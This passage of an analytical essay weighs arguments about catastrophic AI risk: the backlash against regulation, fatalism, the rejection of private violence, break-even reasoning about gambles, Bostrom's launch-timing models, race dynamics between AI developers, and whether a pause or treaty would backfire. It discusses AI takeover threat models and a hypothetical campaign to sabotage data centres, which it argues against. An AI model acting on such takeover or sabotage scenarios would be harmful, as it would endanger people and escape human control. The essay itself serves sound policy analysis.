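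Technology companies also lobbied against strict rules in the same months, as *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (Politico, 2024) describes. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that companies had spent 2023 insisting that they favoured regulation. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI Task Force, said that his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". His phrase fits Amodei's explanation, but lobbying could also explain the change. Donald Trump also succeeded Joe Biden as president and repealed Biden's executive order on AI, as Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) recounts.

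Companies might have resisted new costs no matter how calmly people had argued for them. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed safety procedures and legal liability on developers, which is much milder than a ban. Academics and the industry still fiercely opposed it. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, admitted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

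Voters do not seem to have turned against regulation in the same way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and finds that most of the American public favours regulating AI. If the swing was mainly among politicians, lobbying and the change of government explain it better than public irritation with doomsayers does.

No one has isolated the effect of the warnings themselves. Kestin and Soares note that comparatively little research has examined how people change their beliefs after hearing arguments about AI and extinction. Even for floods, where forecasters have a record of false alarms to study, *Socio-meteorology* (2021) reports that researchers still disagree about whether such alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

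The 2023 warnings also had a benefit that Amodei leaves out of his account. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* says they turned AI safety from a topic discussed in San Francisco coffee shops into front-page news. Without the warnings, politicians might never have considered strict rules, and then a backlash would have had little to reverse.

Opinion within the industry shifted again in 2026. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reports that, after security incidents, AI company employees petitioned the US government in July to help slow the industry. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that several executives had endorsed slowing development by September. The incidents seem to have influenced the employees' petition more than any improvement in tone did. Warnings that went beyond the evidence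 probably gave opponents useful material in 2023 and 2024, but no one has shown that these warnings made the backlash inevitable.

### Calling a view extreme does not refute it

Words such as "doomer" and "quasi-religious" describe how people talk about a danger and don't settle how large it is. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which draws lessons from the cold fusion controversy, calls expressions that dismiss a view without answering it "epistemic slurs". These slurs can create a "reputation trap", in which scientists avoid an unpopular idea because taking it seriously would damage their standing. The trap does the most harm when the stakes are high, because even an improbable warning may then deserve serious consideration.

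Some insiders have held this belief too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes Altman writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This makes the belief harder to dismiss as a fringe view, though it doesn't show that the belief is true.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that a true belief can inspire violence, so it is a fallacy to reject a very high estimate because it would justify terrible acts, as some critics do. These critics would do better to show that the estimate is too high, or that the acts would not prevent the disaster.

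People can also accept a warning but reject the remedy that comes with it. An Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 over fears of runaway AI, while a colleague who shared the concern stayed. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security experts say that the incidents recorded so far call for tighter oversight, not panic.

### Fatalism

A person who is certain of disaster may also stop trying to prevent it. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He is partly right that it is self-fulfilling. If all officials became fatalists and did nothing, Ana's overall risk in the earlier example would rise from 15.5% to 40%, making disaster much more likely but still far from certain.

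A high estimate alone is not a reason to give up. The moderate measure lowers a 99% risk by almost 20 percentage points, but a 10% risk by only 1.1. A fatalist can conclude that nothing is worth doing only by assuming that no available measure would save any of the doomed cases. That assumption is separate from a high p(doom) and needs its own evidence.

Yudkowsky has one of the highest estimates of catastrophic AI risk on record, yet he campaigns for a treaty and rejects the idea that people should "lie down and die". He recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Countries slowed the spread of those weapons for decades without one.

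Enthusiasts can encourage despair as well. In July 2026, experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Someone who hears from one side that AI will kill everyone and from the other that nobody can stop it may give up or take a reckless gamble. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that peaceful campaigns give frightened people something constructive to do, and that without them more isolated people would act alone. PauseAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that campaigners should keep quiet.

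### Lawful force and private violence

The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder in April 2026 for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. It also reports that police said he had carried a document about "our impending extinction". The campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "utterly indefensible".

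Yudkowsky and Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject private violence and want states to act through law. The treaty Yudkowsky favours would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepts that the treaty would ultimately rest on force, as taxation does. But people can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, whereas nobody can predict what a vigilante will do.

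He also argues that private violence could not work. If one executive or company stopped, others would hire the researchers and buy the chips. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails however certain the diagnosis is. Under the break-even rule, no value of *p* can justify such an attack, because it saves none of the doomed cases.

Violence could easily make matters worse. *You can't trust violence* warns that attacks would discredit campaigners, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. Critics used the April attack to discredit campaigners. The Verge reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at what they had helped incite.

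The claim that violence doesn't work cannot be the only objection to it, because that objection would no longer apply if someone found a form that did. Zvi explains in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that people stress futility because it is the less obvious point, while almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. The unilateralist's curse is another reason to reject violence, whatever the true level of risk. If people could use force whenever they felt sure enough, the most alarmed person in the world would decide for everyone else, whether or not that person was right.

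The appeal to law also has limits. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a country that has not signed it, unless that country attacks first. An airstrike on a non-member's data centre might therefore be unlawful, even if every member supported it. A reader of Yudkowsky's later essay objected that states can also be capricious, and that the English Parliament had good grounds for fighting Charles I. Yudkowsky had already conceded, in a reply to critics reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter*, that whether force is lawful does not always settle whether it is right. He said he had been frank about the force his treaty might need so that opponents could honestly argue that the treaty was not worth it.

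## Does a bad default outcome justify a gamble?

A dying patient may reasonably take an experimental drug that would be too dangerous for a healthy person. Some people argue similarly that if an AI disaster is almost certain when governments do nothing, there is little left to lose, so even a measure that usually does harm can be worth trying.

The break-even rule partly supports this. Suppose a reckless measure, such as a hasty campaign to sabotage data centres around the world, prevents catastrophe in 20% of the cases where it would otherwise occur and causes it in half of the others. The measure breaks even at a default risk of 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. It would lower a default risk of 90% to 77%, but raise a default risk of 50% to 65%.

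### What the argument leaves out

The case for the gamble depends on the default risk, the figure people dispute most. Few people put it above 71%, and even among the safety leaders polled in February 2026, the median estimate was 25%. Being fairly sure of disaster is also not enough to justify the gamble. Ines, who thinks the true figure is either 90% or 10%, would have to be about 77% sure that it is 90%. If she gambled and the true figure was 10%, she would have raised the risk to 53%.

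The argument also compares the gamble only with doing nothing, even though a moderate measure is available. The moderate measure saves the same 20% of the doomed cases as the reckless one but ruins only 1% of the safe ones, so it leaves a lower risk whatever the default is. If the default risk is 90%, the moderate measure lowers it to 72.1%, while the reckless measure lowers it to 77%.

Even when no better option exists yet, a gamble can rule out one that might appear later. Suppose the default risk is 90%, but a treaty that would cut it to 30% may become possible in a few years. If the sabotage would make other countries refuse to negotiate, gambling now leaves a risk of 77%. Waiting is better if the treaty has more than about a 22% chance of happening. With a 30% chance, for example, waiting leaves an overall risk of 72%. A person who thinks the chance is only 10% should prefer the gamble,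 so the argument for gambling is strongest when time is short and no other options remain.

Even people who expect extinction could be made worse off by a gamble that brings it forward. If a catastrophe would otherwise come in 20 years, a gamble that caused it next year would deprive the eight billion people alive today of roughly 150 billion years of life in total.

The break-even rule also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which few people would. A war that killed three billion people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Someone might therefore accept a higher chance of war in return for a lower chance of extinction, even if the total probability of catastrophe stayed the same. Others think a permanent worldwide tyranny would be worse than extinction, and would reject a measure that replaced a risk of extinction with a risk of tyranny.

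### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky is more confident of disaster than almost anyone, and by the figures above, the reckless measure would cut a 99% risk to about 80%. Yet his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" is largely a warning against desperate gambles. He published it on April Fools' Day, but its argument was serious.

He thinks survival is so unlikely that people will get discouraged if they aim for it directly. He suggests that they instead try to help humanity die with more "dignity", which he measures by the logarithm of the odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This measure gives people a reason to keep doing useful work when the gains look tiny, but no credit for a scheme that makes survival less likely.

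Yudkowsky expects most desperate schemes to do that. People who dismiss one obstacle by saying "if that's true, we're doomed anyway" usually go on to dismiss others the same way. If a plan needs five convenient assumptions to be true and each has a 30% chance, the plan will work about one time in 400. He also thinks plans for such an unfamiliar problem turn out much worse than they look, so one that seems to have a 40% chance of success has practically none. In the break-even rule, this means the planner has overestimated *s*. If the reckless measure saved 2% of the doomed cases instead of 20%, its break-even probability would be 96%.

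The harm from such gambles is more certain than the benefit. People who propose them tend to dismiss objections, and the gambles take effort from work that would better prepare humanity to use unexpected good luck. Yudkowsky thinks that if people survive, it will be because some of them kept facing the facts until a real hope appeared, and others still trusted them enough to cooperate. Lying to the public for a good cause would destroy that trust.

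He gives no record of how often past schemes have failed, so this is only his judgement. Taken literally, his advice to treat a 40% chance as almost nothing would also count against the treaty he now campaigns for, though treaties at least have precedents. The advice is more convincing as a warning that people who badly want a plan to work are poor judges of whether it will.

Some readers who shared his pessimism disliked the slogan. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but says that talk of dying is demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand, and a player who needs one plays as though it will come. This is sensible because the player can work out the odds from the remaining cards, and a heavy defeat is no worse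 than a narrow one. With AI, nobody can calculate the odds this way, and some defeats are much worse than others.

### When the default is death from old age

For Yudkowsky, the bad default is that companies build superintelligence, but for Bostrom it can be that nobody does, because everyone alive today will die, mostly of ageing and disease, unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom therefore prefers to compare developing superintelligence to surgery. The more common comparison is to Russian roulette, but a person who doesn't play Russian roulette is safe.

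His simplest model, in which launching superintelligence is worthwhile at any risk below 97%, offers only a choice between now and never. In the next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each person has a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one, and the risk falls at a steady rate *r*. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived to benefit. It follows from Bostrom's solution that these effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

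*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

People should launch when the risk falls to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. The starting risk affects how long people wait, but not how much risk they finally accept, because it does not appear in the formula. The table gives some of Bostrom's delays, with the matching risk at launch in the last column.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
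|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

If safety research is slow, launching is thus the best choice in the model even at a risk that most people would find appalling. That result depends heavily on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 97% limit in the simplest model falls to about 44%. In the first-row case where the risk starts at 80%, the same rate lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76. If Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the delay drops back to 27 years.

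The models also do not justify a gamble for the most pessimistic people. In these models, someone who puts the risk at 99% and thinks that safety research achieves nothing should never launch superintelligence, even without discounting. With a 3% discount rate, the same is true if they put the risk at 50%. Yudkowsky could therefore accept Bostrom's method and still oppose building superintelligence.

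Existing people also have conflicting interests. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, then under the formula a person with ten years left should accept a launch at a risk of 48%, while a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long. But everyone would face the same gamble, so a launch timed to suit a dying adult would expose a child to the same risk.

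In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence without asking anyone. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but a survey could test it. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that working out what is at stake can help people choose, whoever ought to make the decision.

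Another objection is that living people want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many want their children to have children, or do not want humanity to die out. Critics added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on a slim hope of immortality. Defenders replied that most people spend and vote to benefit the living. Both can be right, because someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still think extinction would be a terrible loss. Even moderate concern for future people would lower the risk worth taking.

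The model's result also doesn't depend on how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. On that reading, a launch that killed 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would think this gain made the launch acceptable, so a rise in average life expectancy cannot be enough to justify one.

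Finally, the surgery is urgent only if no other treatment is coming. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most people could expect to live that long. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his default outcome more than most of the assumptions he varies.

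Bostrom describes his analysis as one component of a wider view. He says that he would not necessarily endorse its standard all things considered, and that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also points out that no one can choose a launch date alone, because different groups want different dates and none is in full control.

### "Someone worse will build it"

This lack of control gives careful people another reason to build dangerous AI. If less careful people will build it anyway, then by default they will build it first, and a careful company may lower the risk by overtaking them.

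OpenAI was founded partly on this argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI acknowledged the danger of a race and promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

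Some people who left OpenAI came to see it as a worrying rival, as its founders had seen Google. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, arguing that people who take the danger of AI seriously need to work with the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe and to influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival, xAI, in 2023.

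Whether joining a race lowers the risk depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company wins, *g* the difference between the risk if a rival wins and the risk if the careful company does, and *d* the extra risk that the added competition creates whoever wins. Joining helps only if:

*q* × *g* > *d*

Suppose a careless company's AI would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe and a careful company's 20%. If the careful company joins the race with an even chance of winning, and its arrival makes nobody hurry, the overall risk falls from 40% to 30%. But if the competition adds 12 percentage points to the risk from each company, the overall risk rises to 42%. A founder with good intentions and a better safety record than the rival's therefore still has to show that joining would lower the overall risk.

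*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how large the effect of competition could be. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

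Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *e* times the safety level, since that is how much more the team values its own success than a rival's. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the share of races, 1/*n*, that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is:

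1 − μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses full safety and the probability of disaster is zero. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from this formula and the ones Armstrong and colleagues derive for teams that know more.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
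|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Extra teams usually raise the risk too. If a third team joined two bitter rivals and no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

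All the teams in the model dislike disaster equally, and competition alone makes them cut their precautions. Founders who expect to stay careful after they join a race will face the same pressure. When two bitter rivals race without knowing their capabilities, each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If they could instead make a binding agreement to choose full safety, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5.

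The model leaves out much that founders might cite in their defence. It has a single winner and no regulator, and no team's safety research helps the others. It also assumes every team has the same enmity towards its rivals, whereas a company founded out of concern about safety might be more willing to cooperate. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, which could make a rival's AI safer even if the rival wins. But because selfish actors accept bigger gambles, as Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A company that would have waited might launch once a new technique reduced the danger to itself to a level it would accept.

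### Did worry about AI speed up the race?

Some critics go further and say that people who feared AI helped create the race they now want to stop. The best evidence comes from Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he co-founded OpenAI and was in a position to know why it was started.

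This shows that worry about AI influenced who joined the race to build it. It is much harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and cheaper computing power was making large models practical for any rich company. Without OpenAI, another laboratory would probably have built something like ChatGPT, perhaps a few years later. That delay would have mattered only if people had used it well, and fewer safety researchers might have been around to use it, since the same worries brought many of them into the field.

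The claim is therefore plausible for the timing of particular products but unproven for the overall risk. Even so, it weakens the argument from careless rivals. Founders tend to treat the race as outside their control, but their own decision to join affects how fast it goes. Haggstrom criticises Amodei on these grounds for insisting that continuing to advance AI capabilities is the only option. The executives who endorsed slowing down in 2026 may also prefer an agreement to a race, even if none of them would stop alone.

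### From a bad default to a particular action

A bad default outcome is not enough to justify a particular gamble, because people can cite it in support of conflicting actions. A saboteur could cite it as a reason to destroy data centres, a patient hoping for a cure as a reason to speed up research, and the founder of an AI company as a reason to build a new laboratory.

A founder who wants to raise $10 billion for a laboratory that will be safer than its rivals first has to say what will happen without it, including who would build the dangerous system and when. If the nearest careless rival is five years behind everyone else, there is little to prevent. The founder then needs evidence that the laboratory would improve that outcome even after rivals respond, perhaps by hurrying or hiring away its staff. It would also help to name in advance a result that would make the laboratory stop, such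 as falling so far behind that it could keep up only by cutting its safety tests.

The founder also needs to compare the plan with the best other use of the money, which might be safety research that does not require building stronger models, or work on an agreement between the existing companies. The comparison should include what each choice would rule out later, because a laboratory with investors and thousands of employees is hard to close. If the plan puts everyone's lives at risk, the founder owes them an explanation of why they should accept that risk. A campaigner for a ban has to meet the same tests, starting with whether the ban would stop dangerous development or only move it elsewhere.

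## Would a pause or a ban on advanced AI backfire?

People who expect a catastrophe often conclude that companies should stop building more powerful AI. Critics, including some who take the danger seriously, reply that stopping could make a catastrophe more likely. Much depends on who stops, because a single company, a single country and a group of countries under a treaty would face different problems.

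### The case for stopping

Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, without waiting for another warning. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues more fully in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that developers do not know how their current systems work, and that capabilities are growing much faster than the ability to control them. Even if one company learned to control a superintelligence, Miotti argues, nothing would stop another from building one without that knowledge. Miotti also argues that every government has an interest in a ban, because a system able to overpower any country's security forces would threaten the country that built it too.

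Miotti thinks governments could enforce a pause or a ban because so few firms can supply the equipment for advanced AI. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. But better chips and algorithms may shrink the necessary equipment until inspectors can no longer find it, perhaps within a few years.

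Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants something narrower. In November he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Developers could still sell access to existing models and train specialised ones, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Meanwhile, they would fix security flaws and make their models more reliable. The safety researcher Paul Christiano would pause improvements to the most advanced algorithms until security and safety methods are ready. He sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

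In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty that would put AI chips under international supervision. A similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a legal ban on dangerous research with several verification methods. Its drafters believe that it would work if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

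Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a US bill to halt the construction of data centres. Anton Leicht describes and opposes the bill in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). By September 2026, Sanders was also calling for an immediate halt to advanced AI development (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and the UK that would ban superintelligence.

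In 2022, Katja Grace complained in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who worried about AI usually dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. Grace (2026) goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calling the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" compared with those of too little. She adds that the worst that badly designed rules will do is often to slow AI down by accident.

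In terms of the break-even rule, Grace claims that a halt has modest costs (*c*) and rarely causes a catastrophe (*h*). Suppose a halt prevents half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and its costs are as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it never causes a catastrophe in cases that would otherwise be safe, it is worthwhile at any default risk above 2%. If it causes one in 10% of those cases, the threshold rises to about 18%. Grace's comparison is convincing for rules that only waste time or money, but it does not address the view that a halt would itself cause catastrophes.

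### Who would stop

A company can stop developing advanced AI without anyone's permission. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the spare time on safety and resuming before rivals catch up. A company can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps while still sharing safety research. Neither option requires inspectors or force, but other companies can continue. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

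A national law can restrain all the companies in a country at once, much as regulators already keep unproven aircraft and medicines off the market. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws. Restraining other countries is harder because there is no world government to enforce a rule on them.

Carlsmith argues that competition between rival countries over AI may be closer to a *stag hunt* than to the *prisoner's dilemma* many people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

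Suppose your country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.2 and a shared world at 0.6. If neither side rushes, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Rushing alone yields 0.5, so holding back is better. But if the rival rushes and wins, the value is only 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, so your country should try to get there first. Enmity can remove the incentive to cooperate. A country that valued a rival-led world at 0 and a shared one at 0.5 would get only 0.45 from mutual restraint, less than the 0.5 from rushing alone, so it would rush even if its rival held back.

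A government that doesn't believe in the danger would also rush regardless. But Carlsmith points out that when both sides do believe in it, assuming that the other will cheat can be self-fulfilling.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

If a pause stops companies from training larger models but not from buying chips or improving algorithms, they build up an *overhang* of unused chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use everything at once, and capabilities may skip several stages that people would otherwise have had time to study. Critics of a pause were already making this argument in 2023. They added that in gradual development each new system is only modestly stronger than the last, so people can use well-tested systems to help check the new one.

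The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose companies normally quadruple the computing power of their largest training runs each year. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which makes the same chips eight times as useful after two years. Between 2006 and 2021, chip performance for a given price doubled about every two and a half years. The table uses these rates to work out how large a jump would build up during a two-year pause.

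| During the pause | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Jump at the end | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres grow as usual | 16-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold | 24 months |
| Budgets stay flat but chips improve | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 14-fold | 13 months |
| Developers get no new hardware | None | 8-fold | 8-fold | 10 months |
| Developers get no new hardware, and algorithms improve half as fast | None | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 5 months |

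Limiting hardware therefore removes more than half of the jump, measured in months of normal progress. The size of the remaining jump is uncertain because the 2024 estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, which implies a jump of about 3-fold to 28-fold without new hardware.

Even in the worst row, AI is no more advanced after two years than it would have been without a pause. The danger comes from the speed of change, so a regulator could reduce it by raising the limit in steps. If the limit on effective computing power doubled every month, a 128-fold rise would take seven months. This is still faster than normal progress, so the safety work done during the pause would have to make up for the extra speed. If the pause ended because a government fell or a treaty collapsed, the limit might not be raised as carefully.

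The data-centre bill, by contrast, limits new buildings but lets companies keep training models in existing ones, so it would not leave chips idle in the United States. AI would advance more slowly but would not stop, because algorithms would keep improving and companies would keep using them.

### The lead passes to someone less careful

If the most careful developer stops, others may overtake it. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions are expensive and that companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. In Decker's view, a pause by the leading companies would let the trailing ones catch up, and companies would then take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship did not influence it.

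Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of building the first very powerful AI, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 40% if a rival does. The overall risk is 26%. If the company drops out for good, there is a 30% chance that everyone follows and the risk falls to 10%. Otherwise a rival builds the AI, and the risk is 40%. Dropping out would therefore backfire, because it raises the overall risk to 31%.

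Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that critics have attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving prefers, the company moves staff to safety research and products during the pause, and resumes training if others do not follow. If the delay cuts the company's chance of finishing first to 60%, the risk is 28% when nobody follows and 22.6% overall. This pause lowers the risk if the chance that others will follow is above 11%, whereas dropping out for good lowers it only if that chance is above 47%.

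A company following this plan would have to judge whether its rivals were really pausing. Irving notes that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. The company might resume too early because investors were impatient, or too late because a rival had misled it.

The same problem arises between countries. Leicht expects that if the United States paused alone, computing power, money and talent would move abroad, beyond the reach of democratic governments. The data-centre bill includes export controls on chips to prevent this. Leicht replies that supply chains can move over time and that companies could gather existing chips elsewhere. Even with a treaty, one country that refused to join could become a haven for AI developers.

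However, Leicht also describes the AI supply chain as the most complex in history, and a new haven could not quickly replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. Export controls are therefore more likely to protect a pause of a year or two than one of 20 years.

China already has its own AI industry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, still thinks the United States should pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland expects that making the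 risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down unilaterally could not be enough.

A pause could let a dictatorship gain lasting dominance through AI it controlled. That would be a terrible outcome, but the pause would backfire only if the dictatorship was also more likely to lose control of its AI. Carlsmith considers both possibilities serious and criticises safety advocates for being reluctant to admit the trade-off.

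### What would researchers do with the time?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, answered Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover. One reason, which the critics of 2023 had given, is that safety researchers learn by testing methods on real systems and correcting what fails, so methods developed only on today's models may not work on stronger ones. Before 2020 researchers had no general-purpose systems to study, and the critics thought the theoretical work of those years had achieved little.

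The objection that a pause would leave researchers without useful models to study was more serious in 2023, when they would have been left with GPT-4. Models are now much stronger, and developers still cannot explain how they work or reliably prevent misuse. Researchers therefore have plenty to study, but they would learn less each year if no new models appeared.

Suppose the default risk of an AI catastrophe is 40%, and studying existing models during a pause could lower it by up to 15 percentage points. If researchers achieve half of the remaining reduction each year, they remove 7.5 points in the first year, 0.9 in the fourth and less than 0.1 in the eighth. Carlsmith compares such gains with the losses from waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war. If a safe superintelligence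 would end both dangers, the pause should last about four years for someone who counts only present lives, and about seven for someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation.

Carlsmith thinks a pause of a few years would probably be worthwhile, and a longer one might be, if governments could start and stop it rationally and it had no side effects except delay. He puts a lot of weight on future generations, which favours waiting. But he criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly research is reducing it.

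The time gained by a pause would also be more useful if researchers could use AI for safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. The pause would then have to let them run powerful existing models on a large scale. Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose enhancing human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains, so it would need a much longer halt than Hendrycks's list of repairs would.

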